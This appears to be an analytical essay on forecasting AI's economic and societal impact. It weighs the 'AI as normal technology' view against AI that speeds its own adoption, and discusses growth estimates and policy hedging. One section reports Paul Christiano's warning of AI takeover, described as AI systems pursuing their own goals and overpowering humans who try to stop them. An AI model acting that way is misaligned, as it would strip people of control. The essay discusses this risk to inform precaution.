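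### Are earlier technologies a fair comparison?

Which row of the growth table to use depends on whether you think AI will spread as electricity and computers did (the top rows) or is a different kind of thing (the lower rows). Published estimates cover the whole range of the table. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth.

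In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated earlier technologies as the right comparison for AI. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the term doesn't mean that AI will be unimportant. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them.

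Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety. Kapoor and colleagues start their analysis from this point and ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

Their claim has no date or threshold, so testing it requires a more specific version, such as that even if AI surpasses people at most office work by 2030, American economic growth will average less than 4% over the following five years. History supports their view of adoption and response, and they name obstacles that anyone can track. Their view of capability is riskier. They see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. But in 2025 LEAP panellists drew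 a similar distinction between olympiad problems and real mathematics, and it held for about a year. The view is also hard to disprove, because someone who expects bottlenecks can usually find another when the first is overcome.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence about AI. A better objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, so owners waited decades for engineers, managers and new buildings. An AI system that could do the engineers' and managers' work could plan its own installation, write the software that connects it to a firm's records and train the staff. If it could also do research, each generation of AI would help to build the next. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which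 automating both production and research makes growth accelerate, which no earlier technology has done.

The weak points are again adoption and response, because even an AI system that could install itself would need other people's permission. It could draft an application to a drug regulator in minutes, but the trial would still take as long as it takes to see how patients respond. Korinek and colleagues found that AI's help with research added well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. But they left out some of the feedback between AI and research, and think their result is probably a lower bound.

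Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can replace human labour broadly. Multiplying that by the economists' 14% for rapid progress gives a 7% chance that such AI arrives by 2030 and transforms the economy this century. Counting AI that arrives later would raise this figure, and an estimate below 50% would lower it. The self-adoption argument is good enough to rule out a baseline of zero, but it depends on abilities that AI has only partly shown, so it can't justify the 30% row on its own.

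### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals of their own and make the decisions that humans make now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

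A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year on the current path. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month.

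His claim is more precise than most because it includes a definition, a date and rough probabilities. People who expected fast progress in AI capability have had a better record than those who didn't, so his one-in-three estimate deserves more weight than it would have in 2022. It could still be wrong, as Musk's similar forecast for 2025 was.

Slow adoption, the economists' reason for caution, hardly affects the risk of an AI takeover. AI companies already use their own systems, and Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could outmatch people. The slow spread of electricity is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of 10% growth but offers little reassurance about a takeover. How people respond matters a great deal, and Christiano allows for this by giving a lower risk if developers slow down.

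The effect is the weakest part of the forecast. If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's numbers imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to one. Nobody has a track record on that question, because the situation has never arisen. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risk. Christiano has spent much of his career on AI safety, which attracts people who already think the danger is large. But he also sits on the board of a company that would lose money from the slowdown he wants, and he says openly that few people share his view.

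His forecast will also be hard to score. Suppose someone thinks two estimates of the risk over the next year, 10% and 1%, are equally likely to be right, and then nothing happens. That outcome was 90% likely under the first estimate and 99% likely under the second, so their confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

Asking many people the same question under different assumptions can reveal more than a single person's estimate does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that used this method for catastrophes caused by AI. The organisers asked about different speeds of AI progress so that they could partly separate the danger added by rapid progress from everything else.

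### Uncertainty in both directions

The poor record of forecasts of technology's effects is a reason to move an estimate back towards the baseline. It also suggests that experts' ranges are too narrow at both ends. People often take the record as a reason to expect little change, but that is a forecast of effects too, and Krugman's forecast comparing the internet with the fax machine was one of the worst of the 1990s.

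For example, the economists' median forecast for average growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%, with an 80% interval of 1.0% to 4.0%. On a bell curve, a boom (growth above 5%) and a long slump (growth below zero) each have about a 1.6% chance. If the economists' typical error is twice what they think, which would not be surprising given how overconfident Tetlock's experts were, each chance rises about ninefold, to 14%, even though the median stays the same.

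The slump could come from overinvestment in AI rather than from AI that works too well. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports a poll of macroeconomists at the end of November 2026 who expected growth to continue and saw little risk of a recession soon. They thought the most likely cause of the next recession would be a collapse in spending on AI. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026. If they have overestimated demand, AI could badly damage the economy while changing little about how people work.

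Experts have become less confident that AI's effects will be ordinary. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel again how important AI would be by 2040. The experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Given those probabilities, they could not reasonably be confident of growth near 2.5%. Their average rating on the ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But of the people who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

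### Choices that can't wait

Some decisions are the same whichever forecast is right. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a system that pays displaced workers quickly, and that this would prevent $20 billion of harm if rapid change came and none if it didn't. The system is worth building if the chance of rapid change is above 5%, so someone who accepts the economists' 14% and someone who believes 35% should both support it. If it cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 25%, and they would disagree about whether to build it. It therefore helps to calculate the threshold before debating the forecast.

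Waiting for better evidence can make the response too late. If, as in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the paths separate only after 2027, a programme that takes two years to set up has to begin before the data can justify it. Several respondents in the economists' study thought governments would act only once AI had caused visible disruption.

The economists favoured some policies partly as insurance against bad outcomes. As a group, they expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation in 2030, yet 62% supported it, and some valued it as a stabiliser whatever happened to the averages. Retraining for displaced workers had 72% support, though they expected it to add only about a percentage point to participation under rapid progress. They were less sure that retraining programmes would cope in the worst cases, and several warned that automation might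 outpace them. A policy designed for the median outcome can fail in the situation that made it seem necessary, so Karger and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for the extremes as well.

Reversible steps are easier to defend when forecasts are poor. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months, perhaps six to 12. A company can release a delayed model later but can't take back a stolen one. The case for a pause doesn't require his 10% to be right, and might hold at 2%. But if the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning would justify almost any measure against almost any danger. So supporters of a pause also have to show that it would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile, even if rivals abroad carry on.

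Kapoor and colleagues prefer measures that help society withstand harm from AI, because they expect powerful models to be widely available whatever any one company does. Many such measures, such as better defences against cyberattacks, would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

Individuals can also hedge. A student who heard Hinton's advice about radiology in 2016 could have trusted him on image recognition but not on jobs. That student could have trained as a radiologist anyway and learned to use the software.
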